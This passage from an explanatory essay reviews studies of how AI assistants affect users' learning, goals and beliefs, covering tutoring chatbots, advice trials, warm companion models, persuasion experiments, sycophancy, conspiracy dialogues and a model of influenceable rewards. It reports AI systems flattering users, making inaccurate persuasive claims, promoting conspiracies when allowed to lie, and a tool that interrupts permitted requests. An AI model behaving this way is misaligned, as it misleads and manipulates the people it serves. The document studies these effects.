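Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, found a case where students did worse after using a chatbot than they would have without it. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school took part in four math sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced it and then took an exam without help.

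The classes differed in what students could use during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like the ChatGPT of the time and would answer whatever they asked. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4, but had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Teachers supplied correct solutions and common mistakes, which were included in these instructions.

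| Group | Practice score compared with no chatbot | Exam score compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If students without a chatbot had averaged 30 points out of 100 in practice, students with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 and those with GPT Tutor about 68. If students without a chatbot had averaged 50 on the exam, those who had practiced with GPT Base would have averaged about 41.

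As in Atkinson's vocabulary experiment, practice scores were a poor guide to learning. Both chatbots greatly improved practice scores, but neither raised exam scores.

The result for GPT Base fits the definition of dependence, but the students hadn't necessarily lost any skill. They often just asked for the answer, so they may have had less practice solving problems themselves than the students without a chatbot, who did better. An assistant could similarly leave its users worse off by making decisions they would otherwise have learned from.

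Students with GPT Base didn't notice the harm; they didn't think they had done worse on the exam or learned less. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes users will stop relying on a chatbot when it isn't good for them.

Of the three outcomes, GPT Tutor's result is closest to the one where nothing persisted. Its instructions largely prevented the damage, but the large advantage students had during practice disappeared once they lost access to the chatbot. Each exam came right after practice, so the experiment doesn't measure what happened weeks later. It also tested how well students solved problems, not how well they chose them, because everyone worked on the same ones.

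### Protecting thinking at the cost of control

GPT Tutor kept students thinking by withholding something they might have wanted. A designer can also leave the chatbot unchanged and add a second system that encourages students to think before they use the chatbot. Fan and colleagues studied how one such system, ChatWise, affects students' control of their work. In a workshop, 18 graduate students used ChatGPT for programming or writing tasks, first by itself and then with ChatWise.

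ChatWise is a browser extension that comments on each request to ChatGPT. When one student asked for possible options, it asked what the task was, what they had already considered, and what they hoped to achieve. In an earlier field study, students wrote high-quality requests more than twice as often with ChatWise as without it, but this higher rate was measured only while the extension was on.

Some students in the workshop welcomed the interruptions. One said ChatWise had helped them "snap out of autopilot mode", and another said it reminded them to try the problem alone first. Others ignored the interruptions and continued with the task, particularly when they wanted complete code, a full draft, or a small change in wording or format.

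These reactions show that two kinds of control can conflict. ChatWise was meant to protect students' control over their own thinking (cognitive agency), but by interrupting and questioning their requests, it could reduce their control over the task (task agency). Fan and colleagues base this on the students' comments, designs and chat logs, and didn't measure how much control anyone lost. The students also all had backgrounds related to AI or interactive system design, so they may have been quicker than most to object.

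One student followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and ChatWise then criticized the student for asking ChatGPT about those steps. ChatWise's red warning about asking for direct assistance is supposed to protect students' own thinking, but it also appeared for a student who had already solved a programming problem and wanted help only with a formatting error.

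## How assistants shape what users want and do next

ChatWise comments on requests students have already decided to make. An assistant can also affect what its user decides to do, in at least five ways. The man who missed his promotion could encounter all of them.

### Five routes and their tutoring counterparts

| Route | What the man might see | Nearest tutoring counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a next step | An offer to draft his resignation | A recommended exercise, such as JP3's starred problems |
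| Filling in an unstated goal | Answers that assume he wants to leave | Pam the Planner in MetaTutor, who guides students toward seven set subgoals |
| Ordering options | A list with resigning at the top | Wiski's lists of exercises and QuizGuide's targets |
| Making one path effortless | A finished letter, ready to send | InterBook's Continue button, but only in part |
| Acting unprompted | Job openings that the assistant found overnight | None, for work outside the lesson |

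Assistants often offer next steps to people who haven't asked for any. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that a chatbot gave 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange to people who were only talking about their hobbies. A tutor that recommends an exercise does much the same thing, but the exercise serves the goal of the course, while an assistant's suggestion may serve a goal the user doesn't have.

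An assistant also has to guess at goals, because people rarely explain why they are asking. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Simo promises for OpenAI that ChatGPT will "understand your goals" and help with them proactively. Pam also guessed, but she started from a subgoal the student had typed, and the student could reject her version. An assistant can answer as if its guess were right. If it assumes the man is leaving and so leaves out how to appeal a promotion decision, he may never find out that it made an assumption.

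Tutoring research covers the ordering of options best. Wiski's students most often took the first exercise on the list, and QuizGuide's small icons seem to have changed which topics students chose. Which options are listed also matters. *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) mentions the compromise effect, in which an extra option makes an intermediate one look more attractive. If the man is choosing between saying nothing and asking for a meeting, the meeting may seem bold. Once resigning is on the list, the meeting looks like the moderate choice.

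InterBook's readers mostly used the Continue and Back buttons, which suggests that people strongly favor whatever is easiest. But the Continue button only made it easier to read the next page of the same book. None of the tutors made one goal easier to pursue than others, as an assistant does when it writes a finished letter for a user.

### Dots, which act without a request

OpenAI's Dots, AI agents that keep working after the user closes the app, are the clearest current example of software that acts unprompted. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for Pro subscribers only and extended them to the cheaper Plus plan on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes assistants that "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might notice that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the store's price-match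 policy, and start a refund request once the user approves.

Users can also give a Dot a standing assignment. For example, it could watch an internet bill, flag a price increase and look for a better deal (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). American subscribers have to approve any purchase. On ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations, Dots are on by default.

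The approval step protects users from purchases they don't want, but it comes after the Dot has selected what to look for and what to show them. Users can then only approve or reject what it proposes. That hardly matters for a refund, but it matters more in another of OpenAI's examples, where a Dot watches for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences. Someone who was mildly curious about moving might see good listings every morning for three weeks and start planning a move.

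MetaTutor and the Help Tutor also interrupted students without being asked, but only while the student was working, and neither tutor did the work on its own. The trials below tested chatbots in conversations, so they are weak evidence of how Dots affect people's goals.

### How many people follow a chatbot's advice

Luettgau and colleagues, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a trial with 2,302 people chosen to represent the UK population. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

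Both groups got advice, on different subjects, so the 16-point gap between them doesn't measure the effect of getting advice. Trying a new recipe is also a different decision from having a difficult talk with a manager. The trial had no comparison group with the same problems and no advice. The 75.6% is therefore a self-reported rate of compliance, and some participants may have planned to do the same things anyway.

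People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests they weren't just carrying out existing plans. The researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so this is only a hint.

Luettgau and colleagues gave the chatbot demographic details and questionnaire answers for half of the people discussing a problem, which raised reported compliance from 73.6% to 77.7%. This is a small effect, but a questionnaire provides very little information compared with months of stored conversations. The researchers suggest that the effect could be larger in ordinary use.

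People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. More than 60% followed it even when an automated grader rated the stakes as high or very high, based on how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse, and how much time it would take. Luettgau and colleagues worry that users don't adjust their reliance to the risks. That concern is fair, but following good advice on a serious matter isn't a mistake, and the advice here was mostly sound. Only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter caught those before anyone saw them.

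The advice did not improve well-being any more than talking about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than those who didn't, but the same was true of advice about hobbies. As with the tutors, followers may have differed from non-followers from the start.

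*Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people adopted a chatbot's moral advice much less often when it came with bad justifications. Students on Wiski, by contrast, accepted more recommendations when the site gave an explanation with no content. A teenager choosing a math exercise has little reason to examine the explanation, and perhaps people examine reasons more closely when they are about moral questions.

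### A month of daily conversations

Advice changes what people do about one problem, and using an assistant every day may also change whom they want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick both AI and a human, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

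| Assigned topic | AI, first day | AI, last day | Human, first day | Human, last day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the overall rise from 25.4% to 31.9% might have happened over the month without it. But interest in AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group, so what people talked about seems to matter more than the habit of using a chatbot. Interest rose almost as much in the open-ended group, which is closest to everyday use, as in the personal group.

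The groups already differed on the first day, though, by 31.6% to 20.2%, a larger gap than chance would usually produce with more than 300 people per group. One possible reason is who was left in the analysis, which covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded many for missing daily tasks, and people who disliked discussing personal matters with a chatbot may have been more likely to drop out of the group that had to. The effect of topic remained large after Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference. This makes the result more believable, but the adjustment can't make the groups fully comparable again.

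Their finding that AI support is better only when people choose it comes from two experiments, in which 944 people said whether they would prefer to talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. People who wanted the AI and got it rated the conversation higher than people in either group who talked to a human. People who wanted a human and got the AI generally didn't rate it higher, although they were somewhat more satisfied. An automated grader found that the AI's messages were equally empathetic in both groups, so people apparently valued the same kind of support more when they had asked for it.

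Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but the numbers of people who chose each partner beforehand suggest a different emphasis.

| Partner assigned | Chose AI before the chat | Would choose AI next time |
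|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human stranger | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Most of the gap comes from people who talked to a human stranger and then wanted to do so again. They also found the stranger less judgmental than they had expected. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently and the AI's popularity was already high enough to have less room to rise. But someone who saw only the final percentages would probably attribute the change mainly to the AI, when more of it came from talking to strangers.

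### Wanting more while liking it less

A preference can also grow while the pleasure behind it fades. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this by changing how friendly a model was. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list of numbers, v, that makes the model act more like a companion when they add it:

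new activation = old activation + λv

At λ = 1 the model is at its warmest, joking, expressing emotions and taking an interest in the user. At λ = −1 it is cold and formal, and at 0 it behaves normally. Researchers call v a steering vector, meaning that it steers the model rather than the user. Changing λ let Kirk and colleagues vary the model's friendliness by degrees.

The researchers assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional topics and the other half discussed politics. In a second trial, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

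At first, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings fell for the warm models and rose by about the same amount for the cold ones. People found both equally helpful throughout.

Wanting, by contrast, increased over the month. Each week participants rated how sad they were when their conversations ended, and this sadness rose, more steeply with the warm models. Much of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. At the end, those who had used a warm model scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in the future. A single conversation had no such effect, so a one-session test would have missed it.

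Warmer models didn't always have stronger effects. Attachment and the desire for more companionship peaked at around λ = 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was equivalent to about λ = 0.28, closer to that peak than to the coldest settings.

For 23.0% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who use a warm model instead of a cold one, or about 4 in 100, so most participants with this pattern would probably have shown it with a cold model too. Some may simply have been sorry that a paid routine was ending.

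The warm models produced no measurable benefit for emotional or social health after a month. They improved people's mood right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over time. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, where warm models look best.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, whereas trials use conversations that researchers arrange. Software classified the Claude conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read users' messages.

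The study defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. A changed habit alone doesn't count, nor does the loss of a skill she no longer needs. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, the study mainly measures the potential for a conversation to lead to one of these outcomes. In moderate and severe cases, the software also looked for signs, such as regret, that one of them had occurred.

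| What could go wrong | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| The user comes to believe something false | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| The user hands over moral judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| The user hands over actions that depend on her values | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

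The most common way users handed over actions was complete scripting, in which the AI writes a ready-to-send message or plan for a personal decision and the user seems to use it unchanged. This takes the least effort from the user. Some users told Claude they had sent such messages to partners or relatives and immediately regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or actions. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, presumably because they had noticed, but it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. A developer that trains models on these ratings could therefore reward the wrong behavior.

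Sharma and colleagues argue that their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since a user who regrets a message a week later is unlikely to reopen the old chat and say so. That's plausible, but classification errors could make the figures too high or too low. Over 95% of the software's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but there are only four levels. A conversation that a person rated mild and the software rated moderate would count as a success, even though the difference would change the 8% figure.

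Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the assistant. A woman who sends Claude's breakup message word for word may have decided to leave months ago and only wanted help with the wording. The categories mostly describe how much the user hands over to the assistant. The man who asked about notice periods handed over nothing, so his conversation would probably rate as mild at worst, even though it was the assistant that brought up resigning.

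### How people find out what they want

Changing a user's goals can also help them. People often learn what they want by talking it through, and an assistant that never affected anyone's goals would be useless for that. Fourati and colleagues develop this argument furthest. They use "target" for the standard by which someone judges a result, and describe three things a conversation can do to it.

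An assistant can reveal a target that the person already had but couldn't put into words. The man may have spent a year wanting to leave his job, and seeing the letter lets him admit it. An assistant can also refine a vague target, as when he works out that "respect" means having a say in which projects he leads. Or it can constitute a target by changing the standard, as when he comes in wanting a promotion and ends up wanting to retrain as a teacher.

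Their own example is a user who asks for pictures of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realizes she wants a warm, quiet neighborhood café. In the usual picture of an assistant, her target is fixed from the start and only the images improve. Fourati and colleagues write instead

next target = Φ(history)

where the history is everything in the interaction so far and Φ stands for whatever process turns it into a new target. The formula doesn't specify that process, so it can't predict where anyone will end up. It makes the narrower claim that her final target may depend on which pictures she saw, and not only on her first request.

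One objection is that a good enough AI could predict that she will want the café and skip the detour. Fourati and colleagues reply that she might reject the café, because she hasn't yet made the comparisons that would lead her to want it. If the AI adds an explanation that wins her over, the explanation has still formed her target, only faster. This is a good reply, but it also shows how close discovery can come to steering, since she might object if she knew the assistant was searching for whichever explanation would win her over.

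*The Boundaries of Automation* is a theoretical paper and has no data on how often targets change like this. The argument works best for things like images and designs, where the user can look at ten versions and lose nothing. It works less well for the man's resignation, because he can't try that out first.

### What would separate discovery from steering

Steering includes changes that users welcome, so it is useful to ask whether a new goal came from what the user cares about or from how the assistant happened to present things.

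Researchers can test whether an assistant shapes what users want by varying how it presents their options. Suppose 200 people who have missed a promotion talk to an assistant, which mentions resigning first to a random half and asking for a meeting first to the others. If 30% of each half end up wanting to leave, there is no sign that the order mattered. If 45% of the first half and 15% of the second want to leave, the order determined the outcome for at least 30 in every 100 people, and those people can't all have been discovering a wish they already had. Fourati and colleagues propose a similar test, in which people with similar starting targets see different sequences of proposals. They warn that ordinary changes of mind can look like the assistant's influence, but random assignment largely solves this because such changes would be equally common in both halves.

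A difference between the halves still wouldn't show that anyone was worse off. The man might be equally happy as a teacher or in his old job with a new manager. It helps to ask whether he endorses the goal, which Fourati and colleagues treat as separate from whether it has changed. Asking at the end of the conversation isn't enough, because people can adopt an assistant's priorities and experience them as their own. Before he answers, he should have time away from the conversation, know that the assistant raised the idea first, and see the options it left out.

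Even then, a person's endorsement can be misleading, and it is better evidence when the person has the facts right. Most of the Claude users who had taken on false beliefs showed no regret and kept believing them.

A narrow range of goals across many users can also be evidence that an assistant is steering them. Fourati and colleagues call it "target collapse" when a system narrows people's aims too early to a few options it favors. MetaTutor deliberately narrows learners' aims to set subgoals, which is fine for a lesson on blood circulation. But if thousands of people with different jobs and families brought their career problems to one assistant and nearly all came away wanting to resign, it would be hard to believe that each had reached that decision independently.

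The month-long trials have mixed results on these tests. The people who came to prefer AI for personal matters may partly have learned something true, since even a five-minute chat convinced people that an AI was more supportive than they had expected. The warm models are harder to defend in this way, because people's liking fell as their wanting grew. If people had been discovering that they enjoyed AI companionship, their liking should have held up.

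Fourati and colleagues draw the line at manipulation, which they define as steering that undermines a person's ability to recognize, inspect, contest or redirect the influence. By this standard, offering the man a letter is fairly mild. He can see the offer and turn it down, although he may not recognize that it has narrowed his choices. The influence of a Dot that searches for apartments is harder to inspect, because its user sees only the listings it picked.

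## How assistants shape what users believe

An assistant can change a user's goals without discussing them, by changing what he believes about his situation. Tutors change beliefs too, but they have an answer key, which an assistant often lacks, for example when the man who missed his promotion asks whether his manager treated him unfairly. Parts of that question are factual, such as how the firm made its decision, but the assistant has heard only his side and knows few of the facts.

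An assistant could shift a user's beliefs because someone has instructed it to persuade the user, because it agrees too readily, or because it introduces a point of view while helping with something else.

### Models instructed to persuade

Most experiments on deliberate persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

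On average, versions of the model moved people 9.4 points. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to use plenty of facts and evidence helped more, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues used another model to check 466,769 claims the models made, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

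| Version of the model | Shift in agreement | Claims per conversation | Share inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 9.4 points | 5.6 | 16.0% |
| Most persuasive combination (estimated) | 15.9 points | 22.1 | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation for the average version and between six and seven for the most persuasive one.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, attributes them to a model needing so many facts that it eventually runs out of good ones and adds some bad ones. When the team told one model to make information up, it became no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate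 claims also had no extra persuasive power once the researchers had allowed for the total number of claims.

Chatbots may find it harder to change people's views of candidates than of policies. Before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Science News, Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points toward him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points toward Harris. Few changed how they planned to vote. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, people moved roughly 10 points toward a candidate they had liked less.

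Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that even the American shift is larger than the average effect of political advertising. They add that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, although Lin and colleagues had told all the chatbots to stick to the facts. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Voters who don't know a chatbot is trying to persuade them might be less guarded, but they might also pay much less attention than people in a study.

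### How long persuasion lasts

About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, compared with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

Most of the persuasive effect fades over longer periods. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recontacted 2,782 people five to ten months after they had discussed UK policies with a model or a human persuader. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

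The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Immediately after the conversation, the debaters had moved people's views 8.3 points, and the models had moved them 4.6 points more than that. Then 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it.

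The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

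In a separate experiment, the researchers gave people a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. The experiment shows that a model can change what people do as well as what they say they think, but the researchers tested this only with a small amount of money that people had just received.

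An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to persuade anyone, but if the man asks whether he has a future at his firm, it may well give him a long, confident reply full of factual claims, the kind of text that persuaded people most in these experiments.

### Models that agree too readily

A sycophantic model agrees with its users or flatters them more than it should. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases on average. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do this more or less often.

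Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with an agreeable or a critical model. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

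| Experiment | Feeling in the right, agreeable minus critical | Willingness to repair, agreeable minus critical |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The messages participants wrote to the other person showed a similar pattern. After a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

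In the live chat, participants rated the agreeable model's answers as higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Participants often described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair". In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but it influenced them just as much.

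The experiments had no neutral condition, so the table doesn't show how much of each gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues considered neutral replies, but found that people often took them as agreement. An assistant that simply helps with a user's plan may therefore seem to approve of it.

It's also unclear whether people in the live chat became more wrong or only more confident. Nobody had judged who was at fault in their conflicts, so some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers explain in their 2025 preprint of the same title that they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations. For the imagined conflicts, Reddit users had voted on who was at fault, but such a vote is a much weaker standard than the answer to an equation.

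The drop in willingness to repair the relationship is still worrying. Agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If the man hears only that his manager behaved badly, he may not ask for the meeting where he could find out why someone else got the job.

### Opinions that come with other help

A writing assistant can change users' opinions, even though they usually ask it only for help with writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to argue for one side. The assistant's side affected the opinions in their posts, which 500 independent judges evaluated, and shifted their own opinions in a survey afterward.

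A suggestion could do this by giving the writer an argument she hadn't thought of. It could also get her to write something she only half believes, and writing it may then make her more convinced. The second explanation would be more troubling, since she would be persuading herself with words someone else had chosen. The experiment is an early one on a single topic, from when writing assistants mostly suggested a few words or sentences. Today's assistants often write the whole text, which leaves more room for a point of view but may involve the user less in the writing.

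Suppose a man asks an assistant only for a polite email requesting feedback from his manager, but the draft begins "After being passed over again". If he sends it, he has described the decision as a slight, and he may find it harder to think of it any other way.

In Science News, Jacob Teeny, who studies the psychology of persuasion, gives an even more casual example in which a person asks about dinner and the chatbot remarks that the dish is Kamala Harris's favorite.

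People can discount a source they consider slanted. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a misconception they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had been led to see it as politically biased. But users can't discount a slant they haven't noticed, and distrust can also make them resist accurate corrections, as it did in this experiment.

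### From a changed belief to a changed goal

Goals depend on beliefs about what is possible. Imagine a 38-year-old nurse who wants to become a doctor. On a scale of her own, she values being a doctor at 100 and staying a nurse at 60, and applying to medical school would cost her 10 in time, money and stress. If p is her estimate of the chance that she would get in and finish, applying makes sense when

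100p + 60(1 − p) − 10 > 60

which simplifies to p > 0.25. She starts with an estimate of 0.4, so applying is worth 66 to her and staying put is worth 60. Then an assistant tells her that medical schools hardly ever take people her age. Her estimate drops to 0.15, applying is now worth only 56, and she gives up the idea.

The 100, the 60 and the 10 haven't changed. If a researcher asked her before and after the conversation how much she would like to be a doctor, she would give the same answer. But she has stopped trying to become one, and she'll probably also drop the goals that depended on it, such as taking a chemistry course and saving for tuition.

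If the assistant was right, it saved the nurse a lot of trouble, but if it was wrong, she may never find out, because the best way to test the belief was to apply. A student who believes something false about equations, by contrast, will usually find out by getting the next problem wrong.

The persuasion experiments suggest that her estimate might drift back up within a year. By then she may have missed an application deadline or turned down a place on the chemistry course, so even a temporary change in belief can have a lasting effect.

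The example also shows why an average shift in belief is a poor predictor of how many people will change course. A nurse with an estimate of 0.27 would give up after losing 3 points, while one with an estimate of 0.9 could lose 60 and still apply. This happened with the American voters, whose feelings about the candidates moved, but for most of them not far enough to change their vote. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions were unrelated, so researchers studying goals have to measure what people do.

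### Correcting false beliefs

If the nurse had already wrongly believed she was too old when she came to the assistant, a correction could have restored her goal. Conversations with a model can correct even stubborn beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against that evidence over three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

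The paper needed a correction because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset, as Phelan explains for the journal *Science* in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The main finding still looks sound. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, and the main analyses, with 2,044 believers, still showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan also told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

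Other researchers have studied why these conversations work and where else they might work. *Just the facts* describes an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the conversation, in which the effect persisted through most of the changes. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, describes a similar test on antisemitic conspiracy theories and attributes the effect mainly to the facts the model presents. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested the method on 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when conspiracy theories about it were still new.

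The same method can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It changed beliefs substantially in both directions. People it had argued into a theory found it more informative and trusted AI more than people it had argued out of one.

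Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for one. A later correction undid the effect of arguing for a theory. The model was also less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers required it to be truthful.

### Telling correction from manipulation

In these experiments, correction and manipulation look much the same to the user. Both use patient, informative conversation, and both can change beliefs substantially. Users' trust doesn't show which one is happening, since people trusted the misleading model and the flattering one more.

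The clearest difference is whether the claims are true, which someone outside the conversation can check. In the original debunking conversations, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. Those conversations are the closest an assistant comes to tutoring with an answer key. The political persuaders were much less accurate, although most of their claims were accurate too.

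An assistant can mislead users with true claims by choosing which ones to present. It could discourage the nurse with ten accurate stories about applicants over 35 who failed, and leave out the ones who are now doctors. A fact-checker checking each statement would find no errors. To catch this, the checker would also have to ask what the assistant left out, and whether it would have told the nurse the same things if it had been instructed to encourage her.

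## Why training can reward an assistant for changing its user

An assistant can influence people even if nobody told it to. Suppose training rewards whatever users rate highly, and the assistant's behavior affects what they will rate highly next month. Training can then favor behavior that changes the user, whether or not the developer wanted this.

### Preferences that the assistant can change

Standard models of AI decision-making treat the user's preferences as fixed and use them to score the results of the system's actions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a model in which the system's actions can change those preferences.

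It has five elements. The example is a woman who uses an assistant for the reports she writes at work.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible situations in the outside world | Which reports are due and what she has drafted |
| Θ | The possible states of mind from which she might judge things | Wanting to write well herself, or wanting to hand the writing over |
| A | The actions open to the assistant | Coaching her, writing for her, doing nothing |
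| T | How likely each next situation and state of mind is | The chance that a month of not writing changes what she wants |
| R | How good a step is, judged from a given state of mind | Her rating of a month of coaching |

Carroll and colleagues write T as

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

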